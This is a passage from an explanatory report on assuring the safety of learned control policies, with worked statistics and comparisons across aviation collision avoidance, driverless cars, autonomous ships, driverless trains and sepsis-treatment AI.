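so every task passes. Three or more wrong limits among the 200 would be roughly a one-in-a-million event, so the calculation allows for two. For 99% overall confidence, the theorem divides the remaining 1% among 201 possible allowances, which leaves about 0.00005 for each. The limit $\varepsilon$ on the share of unsatisfactory tasks then comes from

$$\sum_{i=0}^{2}\binom{200}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{200-i}\approx 0.00005,$$

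which gives about 7%. The engineers can be 99% confident that the policy reaches the required success rate on at least 93% of tasks, including ones they never tested. If they had known each task's true success rate exactly, the usual zero-failure calculation would have given 97.7%.

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method on navigation problems and on simulated running and walking robots with different masses and sizes. The guarantees held in every environment when the researchers checked them against 10 million runs.

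The guarantee holds only if the policy stays fixed and the test tasks and the new task are drawn independently from the same distribution. A random sample of junctions in Phoenix therefore gives no guarantee for London, and a retrained policy needs new runs. A 99% success rate is far too low if failure means a crash. To limit the crash probability to one in a million per run, with the same confidence for each task, engineers would need about 9.2 million crash-free runs on every task.

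### From a simplified model to the full system

A policy can also become less safe when it moves from its training model to a more complicated system. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) gives a limit on this loss of safety. In its example, a drone's policy commands a tilt angle. The simplified model assumes the drone reaches this angle immediately, while in the full system a separate controller has to turn the drone.

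They first limit the tracking error, which is the difference between the commanded and actual angles. At each step, a fraction $\alpha$ of the previous error remains, and each change of command adds an error of at most $\beta$ times its size. They then assume that an error in the angle changes the probabilities of the drone's next position and speed by at most $L$ times the error. Adding these changes over the flight gives

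$$P(\text{safe throughout})\ \ge\ 1-\delta-\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0+\beta D),$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted failure probability in the simplified model, $e_0$ is the initial tracking error, and $D$ limits the total expected change in the commands.

For example, let $\delta=0.025$, $L=0.1$, $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.5$, $e_0=0$ and $D=0.4$. Moving to the full system then reduces the probability of a safe flight by at most 4 percentage points, so that probability is at least 93.5%. With a slower controller that leaves 90% of the error at each step, the lower bound falls to 77.5%. With the original controller but $D=10$, the possible reduction reaches 100 percentage points, so the formula gives no useful guarantee. The formula is therefore most useful for short missions with gentle commands.

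The result requires six assumptions. The drone's position and speed must not affect how it turns, and both models must move it identically whenever the actual angle matches the command. The controller must reduce its tracking error over time, and the total change in commands must be limited. Both models must start from the same distribution of positions and speeds, and a small error in the angle must have only a small effect on the probabilities of what happens next. A gust of wind that the simplified model omits would break the second assumption.

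Rabiei and colleagues tested each controller setting in simulation from 100 starting conditions. The drone left the safe area only with slow, poorly damped controllers, as the theory predicts. However, 100 flights without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence, and the full system was also a simulation.

### Duties after approval

The UN rules require in-service monitoring, and the draft guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs includes reporting templates and thresholds for critical events. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines in-service monitoring to include data from sources other than the manufacturer. Including such data is sensible, because Austin's school district documented violations with cameras on its buses.

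The EU rules also use a software identification number to link an approval to the software it covers. Under UN Regulation No. 156, manufacturers must assess whether an update affects an approved system. If it does, they may need to extend the approval before installing the update. In the United States, Waymo did not need federal approval for its August release.

Regulators have not settled how large a change to a learned policy should trigger a new assessment. A UN working group's list of further work includes "system updates and thresholds", according to GlobalAutoRegs. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed emergency recovery plans for fleet-wide failures, along with measurable definitions of reportable events, also according to GlobalAutoRegs. A threshold based on how much the car's behaviour changes in closed-loop tests would be better than one based on the size of the code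 change, since a small change in weights can alter many decisions.

Aviation has stricter controls on changes. Manufacturers need approval for major design changes before putting them into service, and regulators can order airlines to correct a dangerous fault. European pilots must also report collision avoidance advisories, but routine reporting was not enough to reveal the faults in TCAS. EUROCONTROL found that analysts discovered severe cases only when they searched for them. Monitoring rules should therefore require crash reports and also name dangerous behaviours to look for, such as passing a school bus.

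To find out how much evidence carries over from one software version to the next, regulators need the mileage and incidents for each version, along with the results the developer predicted before release. If 2 of 40 updates had introduced a serious new fault, the estimated risk per update would be 5%, with a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 17%. That estimate is imprecise, but it is a better basis than an engineer's guess for deciding how much less weight to give earlier evidence. Comparing predicted and actual crash rates in each new city would show how well evidence carries over to new places. In aviation, repeated measurements of traffic and pilot responses would show when an encounter model needs replacing.

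## Which arguments transfer between domains

Some safety engineers want to apply safety arguments from one domain to another, such as from aircraft to cars or from cars to hospitals, but they disagree about how much of an argument still holds in the new domain. Even within one domain, an engineer who uses a car's crash record from one city to argue that it is safe in another has to show that differences such as rain and trams don't change the crash risk.

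### Common principles or local facts

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the established principles of safety engineering still apply to autonomous systems. In a car, a ship or a factory robot, engineers have to look for any single fault that could cause an accident, then remove it or guard against it. The paper describes every autonomous system as a loop that senses its surroundings, builds a picture of them, decides and acts, and it therefore applies the same two analyses in every domain. One looks for errors in the picture that could lead to a dangerous decision, and the other looks for decisions that would be dangerous even if the picture were perfect.

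The best evidence for this view is the range of systems on which engineers have used AMLAS, York's safety assurance method for machine learning components. Paterson and colleagues list emergency braking for pedestrians, wildfire alerts, sepsis treatment and a prostate cancer diagnosis tool. After the cancer tool went into use, an unforeseen hazard emerged. The tool could correctly detect a cancer but mark too little of the tissue. The team then revisited its original hazard analysis, as a carmaker would after an unexpected crash.

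The difficulties may also have a common cause. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) traces the uncertainty in safety assurance to the use of AI and to increasing automation in open environments. Its example is driving, but both causes are also found in other domains. There is also a practical reason to share methods. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama and Wheeler, 2025) reports on a workshop where six regulatory and assurance bodies from different sectors discussed evidence for autonomous inspection robots. The same robot might inspect both wind farms and nuclear plants, and shared methods could save its maker from starting again with each regulator.

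*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020), however, states that using the same method or tool in different domains is "often impossible", and cites separate proposals for robots, medical systems, cars, unmanned aircraft and railways. The strongest reason for this view is that the strength of evidence depends on facts about its domain. EUROCONTROL's 140 million simulation runs are convincing because radar had recorded 12 million hours of real traffic, because a few numbers describe two aircraft in open sky, and because pilots train to respond to advisories in a standard way. Without those facts, the runs would show very little. Reusing a safety case template in another domain can hide this weakness, since the template looks just as complete when the evidence in it is weak.

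The York researchers accept much of this. McDermid and colleagues point out that a humanoid robot presents different hazards in a retirement home than in a factory. In the University of York's *Spotlight profile* (2024), Simon Burton poses general research questions, such as how to argue that a system is safe enough, but he asks for an "application-specific definition" of safe. Neither claims that a test result from one domain counts in another. The disagreement is about how much useful guidance remains without the facts specific to each domain.

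### Four things that can move

The answer depends on what someone is trying to move:

- A method is a way of producing evidence, such as simulating the same encounters with and without a system.
- An argument structure connects claims, as in "the planner rarely proposes a dangerous path, and the monitor stops most of those it does propose".
- A piece of evidence is a particular result, such as the risk ratio of ACAS Xa.
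- An acceptance threshold is the limit that the result has to meet, such as one failure in a billion flight hours.

Methods transfer most easily because they need only suitable inputs. A ship's designer could already simulate encounters between ships, for example. An argument structure transfers if each of its steps is still sound in the new domain. Using a monitor to stop a planner's dangerous paths would make sense on a ship too, but the designer would need new tests to find out how many it stops.

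Evidence transfers only if there is a good reason to expect the same result in the new domain. Thresholds are the hardest to transfer because they combine facts about one industry with a judgement about acceptable risk. The aviation threshold, for example, comes from the accident record of older airliners.

European railway law contains an unusually clear test for when safety evidence from one system can support another. A developer may justify a new system by comparing it with an existing one only if the existing system has proved acceptably safe in use and still qualifies for approval. The two must also have similar functions and interfaces, and work in similar operating and environmental conditions. Two models of train might pass this test, but an aircraft and a car clearly would not.

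*Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems* (WMG, University of Warwick, 2023) makes a similar division, based on ten meetings with more than 30 organisations from land, air and sea transport. The organisations agreed that the domains could share a way of describing operating conditions, a method for deciding what is safe enough and a process for checking simulators against reality. The detailed conditions, the safety thresholds and the required match between simulator and reality would differ between domains.

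The WMG report also shows how little people in each domain know about work in the others. Engineers had been testing TCAS in simulation for about 40 years when the report stated that aviation had used simulators mainly to train pilots, not to assure automated systems.

### What the standards have in common

*Towards a Cross-domain Software Safety Assurance Process for Embedded Systems* (Zeller, Höfig and Rothfelder, 2021) compares software safety standards for aircraft, cars, railways, spacecraft, nuclear plants, medical devices and industrial automation. It combines the standards into one process with eight steps, more than half of which are generic. Engineers in all seven domains analyse hazards, derive safety requirements, rank them by criticality, test the software and compile a safety case.

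Safety levels in the car industry and aviation have similar labels but different meanings. A component built to "level D" has met the car industry's strictest requirements, but in aviation the same label means the lightest requirements that apply to any software. Relabelling would not make the levels equivalent, because aviation ranks failures by severity alone, while the car industry also considers exposure and controllability. Zeller and colleagues add that the domains set different thresholds for acceptable risk.

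The use and form of safety cases also vary between domains. Zeller and colleagues treat the safety case as a concept for every domain, and *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) finds it in both car and railway standards. But *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) notes that NASA reports recommended such cases for increasingly autonomous aircraft, whereas EASA's machine learning guidance did not explicitly mention them. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a seminar of experts from several industries, concludes that safety cases have no standard structure and that their form should depend on the domain and the user.

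The comparison by Zeller and colleagues also leaves out machine learning, where a common approach would help most. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) finds that standards usually adapt existing safety approaches and still make relatively little use of data-based assurance. The similarities are therefore clearest for hand-written software and largely untested for learned policies.

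### Moving the ACAS X argument to driving

The argument for ACAS X is that simulated encounters match real ones and the policy resolves nearly all the dangerous ones in simulation, so it will do the same in service. Considering both a full automated driver and automatic emergency braking helps show whether this argument works for driving. Automatic emergency braking leaves the driving to someone else and brakes when a collision is imminent.

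The argument first needs a representative encounter model. Katz and colleagues note that most airspace encounters involve only one other aircraft. When there are more, ACAS X scores each possible advisory against each nearby aircraft separately and chooses the advisory with the best worst-case score. In their example, two aircraft are equally close on either side, and the result is no turn. On a city street, a car normally encounters several road users at once, and they react to the car and to each other. A system that does all the driving therefore lacks a model as good as aviation's. Emergency braking needs a much simpler model because it covers only the last seconds before one vehicle hits another, when others have little time to react. Recordings of crashes and near-crashes can supply many such situations, although nobody records all road traffic as radar records aircraft.

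The second premise is a small state. ACAS X reduces everything it can't control to a single number. When it chooses between climbing and descending, for example, it represents all horizontal motion by the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. That works because a climb barely affects horizontal motion. A car that brakes changes the time to collision itself, so the same trick fails. Emergency braking behind another car can still manage with four variables: the gap, the two speeds and the front car's acceleration. With 50 values for each, there are

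$$50^4 = 6.25\text{ million states},$$

fewer than the 15 million in the development version of the ACAS X table. A full driver that tracks ten road users, with four numbers for each, would have $10^{40}$ states even with only ten values per number. No one could compute or check a table of that size.

The argument also relies on a standard response. When two equipped aircraft meet, the one with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb". Pilots must give advisories priority over air traffic control, and controllers stop giving an aircraft separation instructions once they know it is following an advisory. Drivers, by contrast, negotiate by edging forward, waving or slowing down, and they often misunderstand each other. Emergency braking avoids most of this negotiation but still depends on the driver behind stopping in time. Cars have the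 advantage that the computer applies the brakes itself, so engineers can measure the response delay instead of modelling a pilot's.

The fourth premise, one policy for everyone, fails for both systems, so each carmaker has to repeat the simulations for its own.

The last premise is that there are other layers of protection. ACAS X is the final layer, after air traffic control and airspace design, which for example sends eastbound and westbound aircraft to different altitudes. A risk ratio of 4% is excellent for a system that only has to deal with the rare failures of those earlier layers. But suppose a system that did all the driving met one situation per mile that would end in a crash unless it acted correctly. If it mishandled 4% of them, it would crash 40,000 times per million miles, compared with about four police-reportable crashes for human drivers. Emergency braking has the same role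 in a car as ACAS X has in an aircraft, because a human or automated driver should already have prevented most of the danger.

Risk ratios are also harder to apply to a system that does all the driving, because there is no baseline without the system. An aircraft without ACAS X still has a pilot, so engineers can simulate an encounter with and without ACAS X. Similarly, they can switch off emergency braking in the simulator and count the crashes. A car can't operate without a driver, so an automated driver has to be compared with a human one, and there is disagreement about which human to choose.

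The ACAS X argument therefore transfers fairly well to emergency braking, except for the part that relies on a shared policy, and badly to a system that does all the driving. Even emergency braking is not easy to assure when it uses a learned pedestrian detector. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, discuss a published AMLAS safety case for such a system under very restricted operating conditions. They call the argument huge and are not sure it is complete.

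### Moving the fleet record to aircraft

Waymo's argument from its driving record also depends on four premises: the fleet's mileage is known, the human benchmark is fair, the software has not changed too much, and enough crashes would have happened by now if the cars were no safer than people. Aviation meets the first premise better than driving does, because airlines' flight hours are well known, but it fails the last, because too few crashes would have happened even if the system were no safer.

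At the jet rate of one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, the zero-failure rule requires

$$3\times 650\text{ million}=1.95\text{ billion hours}$$

without a collision. At 75 million hours a year, that is 26 years of the world's jet traffic, with the new system on every aircraft. Using the same formula as for cars, it would take about 80 billion hours, or over 1,000 years, to detect a 20% improvement. The designers would have replaced the system many times by then.

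A clean record means little at this rate. Before an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., in January 2025, no jet airliner anywhere had been in a mid-air collision for nine years. If traffic had been at today's level throughout, the average rate would have given about a 35% chance of nine years without a collision. Katz and colleagues add that TCAS worked as intended in the Washington accident, so even a collision may reveal little about the collision avoidance system.

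Counting near misses would provide an answer sooner. If one near mid-air collision in ten is an actual collision, as the TCAS analysts assumed, the zero-failure requirement falls to 195 million hours, or 2.6 years. But a new system might change that proportion, such as by preventing the wider misses and leaving the closest ones. Advisories are even more common, and TCAS and ACAS X automatically broadcast each one. At the rate in EUROCONTROL's recordings, a world fleet with ACAS Xa would produce about 4,000 advisories a year. The service record can therefore show quickly whether the system alerts too often, but it can't show whether the system prevents more collisions.

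The zero-failure argument is workable for light aircraft, though not for airliners. American general aviation has about one mid-air collision per 4 million flight hours, so the zero-failure rule requires only 12 million hours. These aircraft fly more than 20 million hours a year in total. If a twentieth of them carried a new collision avoidance system, they would accumulate the required hours in roughly a decade, and if all of them did, in little over six months. Whether the argument transfers therefore depends more on the accident rate and the amount of traffic than on the domain.

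### Ships

Suppose a learned policy steers a ferry at 15 knots across the path of a container ship doing 20 knots. The ships are 5 nautical miles apart and on course to collide at right angles. The gap closes at 25 knots, which leaves 12 minutes before the collision, far longer than the last minute or so in which ACAS X acts.

The international collision regulations (COLREGs) assign each ship a role. When a ferry's course crosses that of a container ship on its right, the ferry must keep out of the way, and the container ship must at first hold its course and speed. The ferry should turn early and sharply enough for the other crew to notice. A policy trained only to keep a safe distance as efficiently as possible might instead make ten two-degree turns. It would pass safely in a simulator where the other ship never reacts. At sea, the container ship's officer might miss these small turns,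 conclude that the ferry was doing nothing, and turn as well.

The maritime regulations come closer to ACAS X's standard response than the rules for drivers do. But they also require "good seamanship" and action in "ample time", which developers cannot copy directly into a cost function. They describe most encounters as a meeting of two ships, whereas in a busy strait a ferry may have to give way to one ship while holding its course for another. WMG recommends a common method for turning the rules of the road, air and sea into a form that machines can use. Different domains could share this method, but a car could not use the rules it produced for a ferry.

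Larger ships broadcast their positions, so engineers can build an encounter model from real traffic. Many small boats don't broadcast, so they would be underrepresented, much like aircraft without transponders in the drone studies. A model built only from the broadcasts would probably make the policy look safer near marinas than it is.

Twelve minutes is long enough for a person on shore to take over, so a remote human is a better fallback for a ship than for a car. But the communication link has to work, and a large ship can't stop quickly or drift safely near rocks. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, plans to follow a voluntary code for autonomous ships with a mandatory one in 2032. Its working groups agreed that each ship should have a human master who is responsible for it but need not be on board.

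### Driverless trains

Some trains, including those on London's Docklands Light Railway, have run without drivers for decades. McDermid and colleagues attribute such successes to a controlled environment, where barriers keep people off the track and signals keep trains apart. A regional train on open track may encounter a fallen tree or a person, so without a driver it needs another way to detect obstacles.

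The German project safe.trAIn developed a safety argument for a learned obstacle detector on a train. The detector is a perception system, not a policy, because it only identifies what is on the track, and other software controls the response. The response is simpler than a car's because a train can't steer around obstacles.

A train must recognise a person from about seven times as far away as a car must, because it takes longer to stop. From 100 km/h, a train braking at 1 m/s² needs about 390 metres, while a car braking at 7 m/s² needs 55. With the same camera, a person seven times farther away covers about a forty-ninth as many pixels. A carmaker's test results for pedestrian detection would therefore provide almost no evidence for the railway's system, even if it used the same network.

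The project reused methods more successfully. Its engineers based part of their process on AMLAS and organised the argument around a list of AI safety concerns, such as inaccurate labels or poor performance in unusual conditions. For each concern they wrote requirements they could check, set a threshold where possible, and chose tests for each stage of development. The same list can serve several domains, but each domain needs its own requirements. Zeller and Schnitzer point out that fog matters greatly for a regional train but generally doesn't matter for a vehicle inside a factory.

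Zeller and Schnitzer report that available methods were sufficient for most of the concerns, including the choice and labelling of data. But the team could not demonstrate that results from synthetic images would hold for real ones, or that the detector was reliable in rare cases, and it did not address how to deal with the detector's uncertainty. Driving has the same gaps, so its methods would not have closed them. Zeller and Schnitzer also say that parts of the safety work on cars could be reused for trains, but that the certification requirements differ.

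### Sepsis treatment

The AI Clinician is a policy that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Vasopressors are drugs that tighten the blood vessels, and doctors use them, fluids or both to treat the dangerously low blood pressure that sepsis can cause. The policy was trained by reinforcement learning on hospital records. Like ACAS X, it chooses actions based on a state, and those actions have delayed consequences, but its safety argument has a different weak point.

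Clinicians do not agree on the right action in sepsis. CLOVERS, an American trial published in 2023, compared giving more fluid with giving less fluid and earlier vasopressors. Among 1,563 patients, 14.9% of those assigned more fluid died within 90 days, compared with 14.0% of those assigned less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In aircraft collision avoidance, by contrast, everyone can see after an encounter whether the aircraft stayed apart.

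Simulation is also much weaker here. The equations of motion show where an aircraft would have gone if it had climbed, but no equally reliable model shows how a patient would have responded to another dose. Researchers can look for patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. If doctor and policy independently agree half the time and a treatment involves ten decisions, they agree on all of them for only

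$$0.5^{10}\approx\frac{1}{1000}$$

of the patients. Records of 20,000 patients would contain about 20 who received the policy's full treatment, and those 20 may differ from the rest in how ill they were.

Medicine can test a policy in a randomised trial, but aviation cannot compare two collision avoidance systems this way because collisions are too rare. Deaths from sepsis are common enough that a trial can be fairly small. If 30% of patients die under ordinary care and the policy would reduce that to 27%, a trial with about 7,100 patients has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Such a trial is expensive but possible within a few years.

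Festor and colleagues applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician. According to Paterson and colleagues, the hardest stages were the first two, in which engineers define the policy's role and its safety requirements. Doctors, machine learning developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe, but they did not need to agree on the best dose. Using past records, Festor and colleagues found that the policy made fewer hazardous recommendations than doctors had in three of the four scenarios defined as unsafe, with no significant difference in the fourth. They then added the safety constraints to the reward and trained a safer version.

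This is the best example in favour of York's position, because the team could use AMLAS to make progress where most of the aviation evidence would have been irrelevant. It also shows that the method can supply little by itself, since only a trial could establish that a policy that avoids the four agreed hazards also saves lives.

The human fallback also differs between aviation and medicine. Pilots train to follow an advisory immediately, whereas doctors are supposed to question a recommended dose. But doctors can reject a bad recommendation only if they recognise it, which is difficult when experts disagree about what a good one is. They are therefore much more likely to catch a tenfold overdose than a slightly wrong dose repeated for thousands of patients.

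One method from medical regulation might suit driving. The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers agree with it in advance which changes they may make to an AI device and how they will test each change. A similar plan for driving software would help regulators decide which updates need a new assessment, although the tests and limits would have to be written for cars.

### Five domains compared

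| | Airliner collision avoidance | Driverless cars | Autonomous ships | Driverless regional trains | Sepsis treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Pilot, following the advisory | Car | Ship, or an operator on shore | Train | Doctor, after considering the advice |
| Fallback | Pilot's own judgement | Stop or pull over | Remote or onboard crew | Brake | Doctor's own judgement |
| Exposure data | Flight hours and radar tracks | Mileage, often unpublished in the US | Broadcast positions, with many small boats missing | Distance run, but few images of real obstacles | Hospital records of doctors' choices |
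| Yardstick | TCAS II and the risk ratio | Competent and careful driver, or human crash rates | Safety of conventional ships | Existing system or a numerical failure limit | Survival under ordinary care |
| Approval route | International standard, then approval of equipment and installation | Approval before sale under UN rules, self-certification in the US | Flag state, usually with a classification society | Independent assessment, then a railway authority | Medical device regulator |
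| Treatment of learned policies | Accepted as a fixed table; a neural replacement is outside the draft standard | Part of the manufacturer's safety case | Goal-based code, voluntary at first | Main standards do not yet cover machine learning | Reviewed as a device, with planned updates possible in the US |
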